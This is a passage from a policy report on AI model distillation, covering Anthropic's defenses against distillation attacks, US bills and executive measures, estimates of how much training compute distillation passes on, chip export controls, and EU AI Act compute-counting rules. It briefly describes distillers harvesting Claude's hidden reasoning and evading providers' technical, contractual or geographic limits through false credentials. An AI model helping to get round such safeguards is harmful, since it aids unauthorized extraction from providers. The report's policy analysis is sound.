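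Evidence since October points the other way. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a reduction of around 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvest. It reports a 10- to 100-fold drop in reasoning tokens in particular, so distillers had evidently been getting some of Claude's hidden reasoning. As recently as July, Sokhansanj wrote that there was no evidence of anyone obtaining full nonpublic reasoning chains.

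The effect of a cut in available text depends on how much a developer needs. If a 99 percent cut applied to Lambert's upper estimate of 400 billion tokens, 4 billion would remain, about the size of the R1-Distill dataset. A 90 percent cut would leave 40 billion, twice the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Either cut might therefore leave enough to teach a student model something useful.

Anthropic doesn't know how long its defenses against distillation will hold, and the results showing that they work come from its own evaluations, according to the French technology site Clubic (*Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*). According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic also wants other American providers to adopt similar defenses, since distillers could otherwise move to a less protected service.

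Tighter access restrictions also affect lawful customers. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude returns nothing, and it concedes that its filters sometimes reject legitimate ones. According to its support site, one of its new restrictions on the use of Claude's reasoning applies to all API accounts using its newest models, but on several slightly older models it applies only to accounts opened since August 31. Clubic reports that several developers have had to rework their software. Each such restriction makes an open-weight teacher more attractive, even to people who never meant to train a rival to Claude.

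But tighter access to closed models could also weaken the open models used as teachers. If Kimi or GLM models owe some of their ability to Claude, then releasing them passes on part of Claude's training compute to people who never had an account with Anthropic. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has acquired a closed model's abilities, others can freely distill from that developer's model. Cutting off distillation from closed models would make existing open models more valuable as teachers but slow improvement in the next ones.

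It is unclear how much losing closed teachers would set developers back. Interconnected expects the setback to be temporary, because China could build a data industry to meet the demand, and expects independent labs to be hurt most. Academics at Fudan University foresee a short-term gap in high-quality synthetic data, followed by faster innovation as developers adapt. Both predictions come from people who are skeptical of the American campaign against distillation.

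### Separating adversarial from legitimate distillation

The training procedure is the same whether or not the teacher's owner has agreed to it. Remler and Hayum of CNAS therefore define adversarial distillation by access and purpose, as extracting abilities from American AI systems at scale, through unauthorized access, to develop models for a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. Unauthorized access includes using false credentials and getting around a provider's technical, contractual or geographic limits.

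Their examples of legitimate distillation are a company shrinking its own model, a customer using a provider's distillation tools, and the Allen Institute's work on Olmo 3. Training on an open model whose license permits it falls outside the definition because it involves no unauthorized access. The definition also excludes an American startup breaking Claude's terms to build a competing model, which may be a breach of contract but does not serve a foreign adversary.

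The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, uses a broader definition, which describes malicious actors who transfer a model's abilities without its safety measures, often by violating terms of service. The definition does not require a foreign adversary, so it could cover more of what American developers do.

Kratsios made a similar distinction between covert, industrial-scale copying and the ordinary distillation that he says plays "a vital role" in open development. Interconnects warns that lawmakers may not distinguish between the two. Lambert doubts that any bill will ban open models outright, but he fears legal uncertainty and paperwork that large companies can manage and academics and small developers can't. He also fears a de facto ban on Chinese open models whose makers abused closed ones, and he sees no immediate substitute for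 them. A domestic replacement that people use would take more than six months to build.

### Bills and executive action up to December 2026

| Date (2026) | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 22 | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Passed by a House committee, but not by Congress as of mid-November |
| April 23 | White House memorandum on sharing information with companies and exploring penalties | Issued |
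| October 1 | China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), barring federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern" | Introduced |
| By mid-October | Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill, barring Defense Department use of many Chinese models | Proposed |
| October 22 | Bipartisan bill for federal guidance on distillation attacks | Proposed |
| November 20 | House committee chairs' report urging a ban on Chinese models in federal systems | Recommendation |

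H.R. 8283 targets the extraction of abilities from American models through unauthorized access. According to CNAS, it would have the State Department assess campaigns and publish a list of the entities involved. It would also authorize sanctions and require officials to decide whether to put those entities on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still called on Congress to pass the bill. A milder proposal from October 22 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter foreign campaigns, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

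In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. But as of October 15, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou.

Section 1651 comes closest to what Lambert fears. Zhou reports that it covers models from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, along with "derivative models" substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling both learned from such models, and their developers did not have to evade any restrictions to do it. Whether the Defense Department could still use either model would depend on what counts as "substantially" derived. Developers who train on NVIDIA's published datasets could face the same question.

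According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the November report also pairs concern about American companies' growing use of Chinese open models with a claim that some Chinese developers progressed faster by distilling American models. Uren calls the report's account of the specific security risks "a bit handwavy" and prefers its recommendation that the United States build up its own open models.

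By early December, Congress was putting most of its effort into chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the final defense package, which still needed a vote. None of the three is a distillation bill. H.R. 8283 will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what form their AI work will take.

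## Does distillation multiply the compute a release passes on?

Section 1651 would reach past a Chinese model to the models distilled from it. A similar argument about compute would credit a release with much of what its students can do. It has four premises:

1. Teaching a student takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the teacher.
2. The student gains abilities that would otherwise have taken far more compute.
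3. This gain is larger than what people get from running or fine-tuning the released weights.
4. Teaching doesn't use up the teacher, so any number of developers can repeat it.

If all four premises hold, a release passes on more compute through its students than through direct use, and the total grows with every new student. It is hard to dispute that teaching takes little compute and can be repeated. The weakest premise is that students gain more than direct users do, and the conclusion depends mostly on it.

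"Multiply" can also mean several things. One developer may get a model that performs as if it had been trained with several times the compute the developer used. Many developers may each get such a model from the same teacher. Or the gains may compound over generations as students become teachers. Any one of these could happen without the others.

### Teaching takes little compute

DeepSeek generated the examples for R1's students with about 1/12,500 of the compute that went into R1. Generation can take a more noticeable amount of compute when the teacher writes pretraining text. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff, estimates that generating synthetic data with GPT-4o took up about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's Phi-4, and calls this a relatively extreme case. GPT-4o is much larger than Phi-4, so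 this was almost certainly a small fraction of GPT-4o's own training compute.

The compute needed to generate a student's training examples can also fall almost to zero. Developers normally discard the attempts a teacher makes during reinforcement learning (RL) and later run the finished teacher to produce training examples. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) instead trained students on the saved attempts, which came in groups of 16 per problem. They fine-tuned each student on problems the teacher had always solved, then used preference tuning on problems it had sometimes solved, pairing a correct attempt with a wrong one. From each group, they picked the attempt to which the teacher had assigned the highest probability, because students tended to rank the attempts the same way.

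On average, these students did as well as students trained on fresh answers. The selection mattered, since fine-tuning alone on the saved attempts gave worse results, and preference tuning alone failed with weaker students. The method avoided generating about 76 million tokens, which would have taken a teacher of R1's size about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a 700,000th of R1's training compute. That saving is trivial for one student but would be larger for a developer that teaches many students from a big archive. The archive isn't part of the weights, though, so outsiders can use it only if the teacher's developer publishes it.

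The small amount of compute that distillation takes is weak evidence of how much compute it passes on. If passing on a teacher's abilities with little training compute counted as multiplying compute, using the teacher directly would multiply it without limit, because downloading its weights takes no training compute. Distillation also takes little compute only because the student has already gained a lot of ability from pretraining, which takes far more.

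### What one student gains

A student can gain a lot from having a teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters, and it took 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT, according to Epoch AI. The 97 percent figure isn't a measure of how much of BERT's compute distillation passed on, because the last few points of ability usually take a disproportionate share of a model's training compute. DistilBERT's developers also started it from some of BERT's layers, so part of what it inherited came through the weights.

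Newer students also tend to score below their teachers until they get further training. Boizard and colleagues trained students on traces from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Their best student, with 14 billion parameters, came within about 5 points of the teacher on multiple-choice tests, but on open-ended mathematics problems it scored 74.7 percent and the teacher scored 92.1 percent.

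R1's students allow a rough check on the re-use efficiency, α, which is the share of the teacher's adjusted compute that carries over. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter student's base model took about seven eighths of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into R1. Under Matthew Barnett's formula, this student would therefore have more adjusted compute than R1 if α were above about an eighth. But the student scored below R1 on AIME, MATH and GPQA.

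This could mean that α was below one eighth, or that R1's adjusted compute is well above 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second is likely for tests that reward long reasoning, where RL greatly raised R1's scores. The formula also adds the student's compute to the teacher's as though their contributions did not overlap. But Alibaba and DeepSeek both trained on huge collections of web text, so much of what R1 could teach about the world was already in the Qwen student.

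The premise still holds despite these doubts, because a student usually does better than it would have with the same compute and no teacher. But the doubts make it hard to say how much better.

### What a student adds to the released weights

Anyone who can generate traces with an open-weight teacher can already run that teacher. They had all of its abilities before they trained a student. In Barnett's terms, a downloader has the use of a model with the teacher's full adjusted compute, A(teacher), while the student has C + α × A(teacher), where C is the compute used on the student. The student comes out ahead only if

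C > (1 − α) × A(teacher)

If α is 0.5 and the teacher was trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, C would have to exceed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute of Olmo 3's main pretraining run. Few people who distill models use that much themselves. Many start from another company's base model, which can bring C up to that level, but then part of the credit belongs to the base model's release.

People still have good reasons to make students, although most of them don't show up in a count of training compute. One is that students can take less compute to run. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so its 32-billion-parameter student saves only 14 percent of the compute per token, while its 1.5-billion-parameter student uses about a 25th as much as R1. The small student also solves fewer of the contest problems on AIME, so if their answers were equally long, it would use about a ninth as much compute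 as R1 for each problem solved. The real saving is probably smaller, since Boizard and colleagues found that students' wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as their right ones.

Generating a trillion tokens with R1's 7-billion-parameter student instead of R1 saves about 6 × 10²² FLOP, over a hundred times the compute used to train the student on R1's examples. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less to run than frontier models. These savings are in the compute used to run models, and a release passes them on in addition to training compute.

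Hardware is another reason. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes and needs a server with many chips, while the 7-billion-parameter student takes up 7 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Someone with only a laptop would have to rent R1 from a host, so the student adds to what they can run themselves.

A student can also have a newer design. Barnett, in his 2023 report for Epoch AI, compared distilling an old model with continuing to train its weights, perhaps after enlarging it. Continued training keeps everything the old model learned, but an old design may not be able to use all the progress in training methods since then. With P for the gain in efficiency from newer methods and β for the share of that gain the old design can use, the two options are roughly

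continuing the old weights: A = β × P × C + A(teacher)

distilling into a new design: A = P × C + α × A(teacher)

Suppose that newer methods are 2.5 times as efficient, that α and β are both 0.5, and that the developer's own compute and the teacher's adjusted compute are both 1. Continuing the old weights gives 2.25, and distilling into a new design gives 3. If the developer's compute is only 0.1, the results are about 1.13 and 0.75. Distilling into a new design is therefore better than building on the old weights only for developers with plenty of compute, contrary to the usual view that distillation helps the poorest developers most.

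A student can also learn from several teachers, as Nemotron 3 Ultra did. *WorkFactory* (2026) trained the same Qwen model on professional tasks with either GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the teacher. GLM-5.3 used more steps and tool calls than DeepSeek's model, and so did its student. Students evidently pick up different habits from different teachers, so a developer may gain something by mixing teachers. But both students clearly beat the untaught model, so a second teacher probably adds much less than the first. If so, an estimate that credits each release with the full gain would count most of it twice.

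Finally, a student gives its developer a starting point for further training. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), strong open models such as R1 and Qwen3 commonly learn by imitation first, and RL then improves their judgment. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on data from a newer version of R1 with 671 billion parameters, then ran RL on one subject after another. The resulting student outscored its teacher on some tests.

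| Test | Student after fine-tuning | Student after RL | R1, the teacher | Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 66.1 | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 70.4 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 | 64.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 76.0 | 77.0 | 85.0 | 77.6 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 | 27.4 |

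On competitive programming, the student was 9 points behind R1 when imitation ended. Its own RL then added 11 points and put it ahead. That RL counts toward the student's own compute, C, so none of the lead came from R1. In science and general knowledge, where RL added only about a point, the student stayed far below R1.

R1's release still contributed something here. NVIDIA could have continued RL directly on R1, but each token would have taken about 2.6 times as much compute as with a 14-billion-parameter student, on far larger machines. The small student also ended up better than R1 at programming contests, and nobody could have gotten such a model from R1's weights without more training. This is the best support for the premise that students offer more than direct use of the original model, but it applies to one area and required a developer with a good RL program.

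### A hundred students of one teacher

Suppose a lab distills a hundred similar students from R1 and each inherits a quarter of R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The inherited compute adds up to 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times what DeepSeek used to train R1. But this sum counts the same training run many times, because the lab has roughly the same abilities in a hundred versions and could delete 99 of them without losing much.

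By the same method, a hundred downloads of R1 would be worth 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the total for the same number of students, because each copy retains all of R1's training compute and a student retains only a share. Any argument that students multiply compute because there are many of them applies at least as well to copies of the weights.

The total would mean more if the students belonged to a hundred separate developers. Even then, it would measure compute saved only for developers who would otherwise have trained such a model themselves. If five of them would have used another 10²⁴ FLOP each, the release would have saved 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other 95 would have models they would not otherwise have had. This may matter a great deal for competition or misuse, and counting the developers is the best way to describe it.

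Many developers can also reuse the same released weights directly. Luong reports that Hugging Face hosts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. That figure includes fine-tuned versions, merged models and compressed copies, so most of these models build on Qwen's weights. Some of the fine-tuning data surely came from other models, but the count doesn't separate those cases.

The same problem comes up when developers report how much compute went into a model. If everyone who trained on R1's outputs added R1's training compute to their own total, the same run would be counted dozens of times. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that developers count the teacher models they use for distillation but leave out open resources. Under that rule, an outside developer could presumably leave out a teacher it downloaded for free.

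### Students that become teachers

Gains that are modest for one student might still compound over time. Barnett's formula describes a lab that trains a new model every year, with last year's model as the teacher:

A(n) = C(n) + α × A(n − 1)

The lab's compute, C, grows by a factor of r each year. Suppose that A eventually settles at some fixed multiple, g, of C. Last year's adjusted compute was then g × C(n) / r, so

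g = 1 + α × g / r, which gives g = r / (r − α)

If budgets grow 4.2-fold a year, the figure Barnett used, the long-run gain is about 1.3 even if α is 1 and the student inherits everything. If α is 0.5, it is about 1.14. Most of the gain comes in the first step because older models used much less compute. Last year's model had less than a quarter of this year's compute, and the one before it had less than a 17th. With an α of 1, the ratio is therefore 1.24 in the second year and 1.29 in the third. Epoch AI's more recent article puts pretraining compute growth at 4 to 5 times a year, which would limit the long-run gain to between 1.25 and 1.33.

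The gain from reusing old models is larger if training budgets grow slowly. Barnett calculated that if budgets stayed flat and only the chips improved, by about 1.3 times a year, this recycling could multiply a lab's compute by up to 4.1.

When students are distilled in a chain and add no compute of their own, each inherits less than the one before. If each student inherits half of its teacher's compute (α = 0.5), the second student inherits a quarter of the first teacher's compute and the third inherits an eighth.

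Some people expect generations to compound in a different way. A model with more time to think or check its work can write better answers than it normally would. Its developer can train the next model on those answers and repeat the process. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* calls this iterated distillation and amplification and regards it as a possible form of recursive self-improvement, at one end of a range of outcomes. R1's training included a small loop of this kind, with fine-tuning on the RL model's best answers followed by more RL. But producing the better answers takes new compute each round, so the improvement comes partly from that compute. The loop also fits most naturally inside the lab that owns the model, though an open release lets others run it if they have the chips.

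Barnett acknowledges that his model assumes algorithms improve on their own. If better models speed up AI research, reusing them could be worth more than the formula gives, though he does not say how much more.

### A recipient with a tenth of the budget

In Barnett's model, the student's developer always has more compute than the teacher's did. People who learn from someone else's open release are often in the opposite position. If a developer has a tenth of the teacher's adjusted compute and α is 0.5, then

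A/C = 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

This illustration applies the formula outside the case Barnett designed it for. The formula also has no upper limit. With an α of 1, it gives a ratio of 11, which would put the student 10 percent above its teacher, but a student that only imitates shouldn't end up much above its teacher's level.

Still, distillation helps a lab with little compute proportionally more, because the teacher contributes the same amount to everyone. Suppose a lab with as much compute as the teacher's developer used learns from the same open teacher. Its adjusted compute rises from 1 to 1.5, while the smaller lab's rises sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6, so the gap between them shrinks from tenfold to 2.5-fold.

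The poorer lab could also run the teacher instead of training a student, which would put it at 1. Distillation gives the lab a sixfold gain compared with no release, but the student has only 60 percent of the adjusted compute of the teacher, which the lab already had.

The result is similar to the conclusion of Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on whether labs with little compute can keep up with the frontier. Epoch AI considers three routes: inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods, and training on stronger models' outputs. Each route helps a lab catch up only if it helps that lab more than its rivals. Epoch AI doubts that invention favors labs with little compute, because testing ideas takes compute, and notes that frontier labs can copy methods too. It considers training on a stronger model's outputs the most promising route and thinks this could bring labs very close to broad frontier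 abilities with several times less compute. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, except for narrow abilities, and calls its evidence patchy.

That judgment also compares a student with a similar model trained without a teacher. It doesn't cover whether the student beats the teacher's own weights, because the essay is mostly about closed teachers, whose weights nobody can download. For an open teacher, severalfold therefore estimates how much compute distillation saves someone who needs a new model, and it would be too high as an estimate of what distillation adds to the release.

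The teacher's advantage also shrinks over time. If everyone's budget grows 4.2-fold a year, the sixfold gain in the example falls to about 2.2-fold for a student trained one year after the release and 1.3-fold after two years, because the same teacher counts for less against a larger budget. If we also count progress in algorithms, with effective compute growing 10.5-fold a year, the gain falls to 1.5-fold after one year. The released weights lose value in the same way, so this doesn't favor either route, but a single release passes on much less than a steady series of releases.

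### What follows for limits on chips

Chip export limits reduce a developer's own compute, and distilling from an open-weight model makes up for part of the loss. Analysts disagree about what this means for the limits.

Some think export controls have lost much of their force. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress depends less and less on computing power and that Chinese labs are adapting to the constraints, citing DeepSeek. An article in Just Security accepts that controls may buy time, but not that they can determine who leads once open releases, fine-tuning and adaptation have spread capabilities worldwide. Luong argues that the controls target frontier training and miss the small, specialized models that developers can build from open models with modest hardware and that China is putting into factories.

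All three arguments are stronger as claims about open weights than as claims about distillation. A factory that fine-tunes a Qwen model is using Alibaba's weights, and it would benefit just as much if nobody had trained a student model on Qwen's outputs. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, points to a mismatch in US policy: the government withdrew its rule on exporting model weights in May 2025 but kept restricting some chips. That mismatch would exist without distillation, because people can download the models.

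Others think that compute still decides who is at the frontier. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* calls it the deciding factor as Chinese and American models approach parity. A Just Security article estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023 and attributes the gap partly to America's advantage in compute. ARI's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* denies that DeepSeek's success shows that chip controls failed, and notes that the company's chief executive named chips, not money, as its problem. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's claim that distillation at scale still takes substantial compute, so chip controls limit it directly.

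Generating the traces takes little compute, and a closed teacher model runs on its provider's chips. Much more compute goes into pretraining the student, continuing its RL and running the experiments for both. Chip limits restrict all of this work, and a teacher replaces only part of it.

The size of the compute gap supports the view that controls still matter at the frontier. Luong lists xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵, a 33-fold difference between the largest American and Chinese training runs of 2025. A fivefold saving from distillation would still leave a gap of nearly sevenfold. That remaining gap probably overstates the difference in ability, since Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 is inefficient for its size. But a severalfold saving doesn't close a gap of tenfold or more. According to the essay, the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or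 three years and could widen as American companies build larger data centers.

The controls were already weak below the frontier. A developer in China can get the abilities of the best open model by downloading it, and distillation adds little beyond letting it make its own new model at that level.

The clearest effect of distillation on chip limits may come after training. Reasoning models write long answers, so a country needs chips to run them for many people. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Jordan Schneider argues that this strengthens the case for export controls, and Lennart Heim, an expert on AI chips, agrees. GovAI concludes that open weights would matter somewhat less if good performance required heavy computing at each use. Smaller students ease that constraint, because the same chips can serve more people. The benefit is limited, though. R1's smallest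 student takes the least compute to run but lost the most ability, and the 32-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's ability but takes almost as much compute per token as R1.

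## How laws count a teacher's compute

Some laws regulate AI models by training compute, on the assumption that more compute makes a model more capable and possibly more dangerous. Distillation weakens that link because, in Barnett's terms, the laws measure C, the compute a developer used, while a student's abilities reflect A, its adjusted compute. A regulator could ignore the teacher's compute, count only the compute used to produce the teaching data, or count part of the teacher's own training compute toward the student's total. The European Union has written detailed rules on this, while the United States has dropped the two federal measures that raised the question.

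### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Releasing a model under a free and open-source license exempts developers from some of the act's paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

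The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the compute. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

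The general rule is that developers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The act's preamble names pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The guidelines settle most of the cases that matter for distillation.

| Compute used for | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning the student | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded data | Yes |
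| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher used for distillation | No |
| Training other weights that the student starts from or merges | Yes |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | No |

The exemption for synthetic data covers public data, whether or not the model that wrote it is public. If a developer downloads an open-weight teacher and generates traces privately, the compute for those traces counts, just as it would with a closed teacher. The Commission exempts public data because it may be impossible to distinguish from the other public text a model trains on. The guidelines don't mention the compute a teacher uses to supply probabilities or grade a student's text, but the general rule seems to include it.

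Leaving out the teacher's training avoids counting the same run again for every student, but it creates an odd difference between two ways of merging specialists. If a developer averages the weights of several specialists, the compute used to train each one counts. If it distills them into one model, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the guidelines' wording lets it leave out their training. A reinforcement learning run as long as R1-Zero's would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP on a model of Ultra's size. Counting ten such runs, one for each of ten specialists, would raise Ultra's total from 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

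The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. They generally treat a model above it that can generate language as a general-purpose model with basic duties, such as a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The consultation draft suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts toward this threshold, so compute used to generate synthetic data seems not to count. Even the base model of R1's smallest student, at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, is above the threshold.

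According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lawmakers amended the act in 2026 and it will take full effect in 2028. The main changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) postpone duties for high-risk systems and ban tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Neither change affects how developers count compute. Mondaq dates the publication of the general-purpose guidelines to July 18, 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's text. This is probably a mistake, but Mondaq could be referring to a revised version. The Commission has said that its list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

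### Three students under the EU rules

Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each token. It generates 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text, and a developer keeps 4 trillion of them. Generating all 10 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the student on the kept text and a good deal of other text takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Who makes the student | Student's count (FLOP) | Over the threshold? |
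|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own developer, with private text | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes, and the student may share the teacher's status anyway |
| A stranger who downloads the teacher and generates text privately | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| A stranger who trains on the same 4 trillion tokens from a public dataset | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |

The second and third students are the same model, but only one is over the threshold. The result also depends on counting the discarded text. If the stranger who generated the text had to count only the tokens they kept, the total would be 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold.

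The guidelines do not say who must have published the data, or when. A developer that generated text and then published it could apparently leave that compute out of its total. The Allen Institute published the data for Olmo 3 for other reasons, but it could apparently leave out the compute too. If generating that data took as much compute as pretraining, which is possible given Lambert's estimate of millions of GPU hours, Olmo 3's total would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the data were private and about 10²⁴ FLOP if it were public.

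The rule makes little difference for reasoning traces. Writing the 800,000 examples used for R1's students took about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.003 percent of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The rule matters only for developers who generate pretraining text on a very large scale and are already close to the threshold. Inkling's pretraining alone took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is already over it, so the compute Kimi K2.5 used to write Inkling's fine-tuning data hardly affects its status. The guidelines accept estimates that are off by up to 30 percent, which is more than the traces add.

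A further rule applies when the teacher's developer also trains the student. The guidelines treat a large pretraining run as the start of a model's "lifecycle" and any later development by the same company as part of the same model. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. If a lab prunes its large model and repairs it through distillation, the lab would probably have the same duties for the small version, however little compute it took to make. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that smaller or more efficient variants remain general-purpose models if the larger model met the test. A student with its own large pretraining run is harder to classify, because that run could start a new lifecycle.

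Outsiders who modify a released model, by contrast, become responsible for the result as a new model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Three passes over R1's traces took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. A third of its base model's pretraining compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 400 times as much. By this measure, DeepSeek did not create a new model for which it would be responsible.

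But distillation changed what these models could do. In Guha and colleagues' tests, R1's 7-billion-parameter student solved more than three times as many AIME 2024 problems as an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size. The one-third rule is based on the assumption that a small amount of compute makes a small change, and training on reasoning traces is a clear exception. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the rule at present. It also calls the rule indicative, so it could still treat a particular student differently.

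### Should generating the data count at all?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends leaving out the compute used to generate most synthetic data. Under its proposal, compute counts if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training signals tied to the model's current state. Generating text that any developer could reuse meets neither condition. The study presents the views of outside experts, not those of the Commission.

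They would therefore treat the forms of distillation differently. They would not count the compute used to write reasoning traces, because one stored set of traces can train many models. In probability matching, the teacher runs as part of the student's training, so they would count the teacher's forward passes but not the compute used to train the teacher.

This distinction is less clear than it looks. A developer can save a teacher's probabilities, as Busbridge and colleagues considered doing for a whole web dataset, and reuse them to train other students. The case for counting the teacher's compute is stronger in on-policy distillation, because the teacher scores text the student has just written.

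Erben and colleagues give several reasons for leaving out synthetic text:

- **Discarded data.** One developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best 1 percent of 100. Each ends up with one training example, but the second used ten times the compute. There is no standard amount of compute per example, so a regulator cannot work it out from the finished dataset.
- **Unknown origin.** It is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, and harder to tell which model wrote it. UltraFeedback, a public set of model answers with ratings, drew on 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute nobody outside their companies knows.
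- **Unequal treatment.** Companies that generate data themselves should not face a different count from companies that get it elsewhere, since both train on it in the same way.

The guidelines address the first problem by counting all the compute, including what was spent on discarded answers. A developer that ran the teacher on its own chips and kept records can do this, but it is much harder for one that bought text through a paid interface, because the provider may not disclose how much compute each token took. Exempting public data avoids much of the second problem but makes the third worse, as the example of the two strangers shows.

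The main argument for counting private synthetic data is that the act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. A rule that ignored it would also let developers move compute out of training and into data generation, where it wouldn't count toward the total. Epoch AI estimates that synthetic data took a quarter of the pretraining budget for Phi-4, so the amounts can be significant.

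Erben and colleagues also suggest that developers should not have to track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total. For Nemotron 3 Nano, rewriting web pages took about 5 percent as much compute as pretraining, so NVIDIA would not have to track it in detail. Phi-4's data would not qualify for this exemption. The rule would spare most developers who use teachers the hardest part of the accounting while still covering the extreme cases.

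They also suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since the developer may have left something out. A good distilled model would look suspicious by this test even if its developer had reported everything correctly.

### Two proposals to charge students with more

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, argue that distillation lets developers avoid regulation. A lab could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that stays below. It could also use a teacher below the threshold to train a student as capable as a model above the threshold. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines and found that the AI Act didn't address this kind of reuse. The lifecycle rule includes development before a model reaches the market, so it may now cover the unreleased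 teacher, but only if the student counts as the same model.

Their first proposal would cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. This is simple and does not require estimating how much ability the teacher passed on. But it produces strange results with open teachers. Erben and colleagues put the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule would cover every student of that model. R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, is below the threshold, so having it as a teacher would not bring a student under the rule, even though R1's students are among the best-known distilled models.

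The proposal also sets no minimum amount of training on a teacher's output. A small model trained on a thousand answers from Llama 3 405B would face the same duties as one trained on trillions of tokens from it. Someone who trains on a public dataset may not know which models wrote it, let alone how much compute was used to train them.

The argument for the rule is much stronger when the teacher is secret, because the student may be the only way the teacher's abilities reach the public. Without the rule, regulators would see only the student's modest compute. When the teacher's weights are public, people can download the teacher itself, and its developer already has duties under the act. Regulating the student as well adds little protection unless the student can do something the teacher can't.

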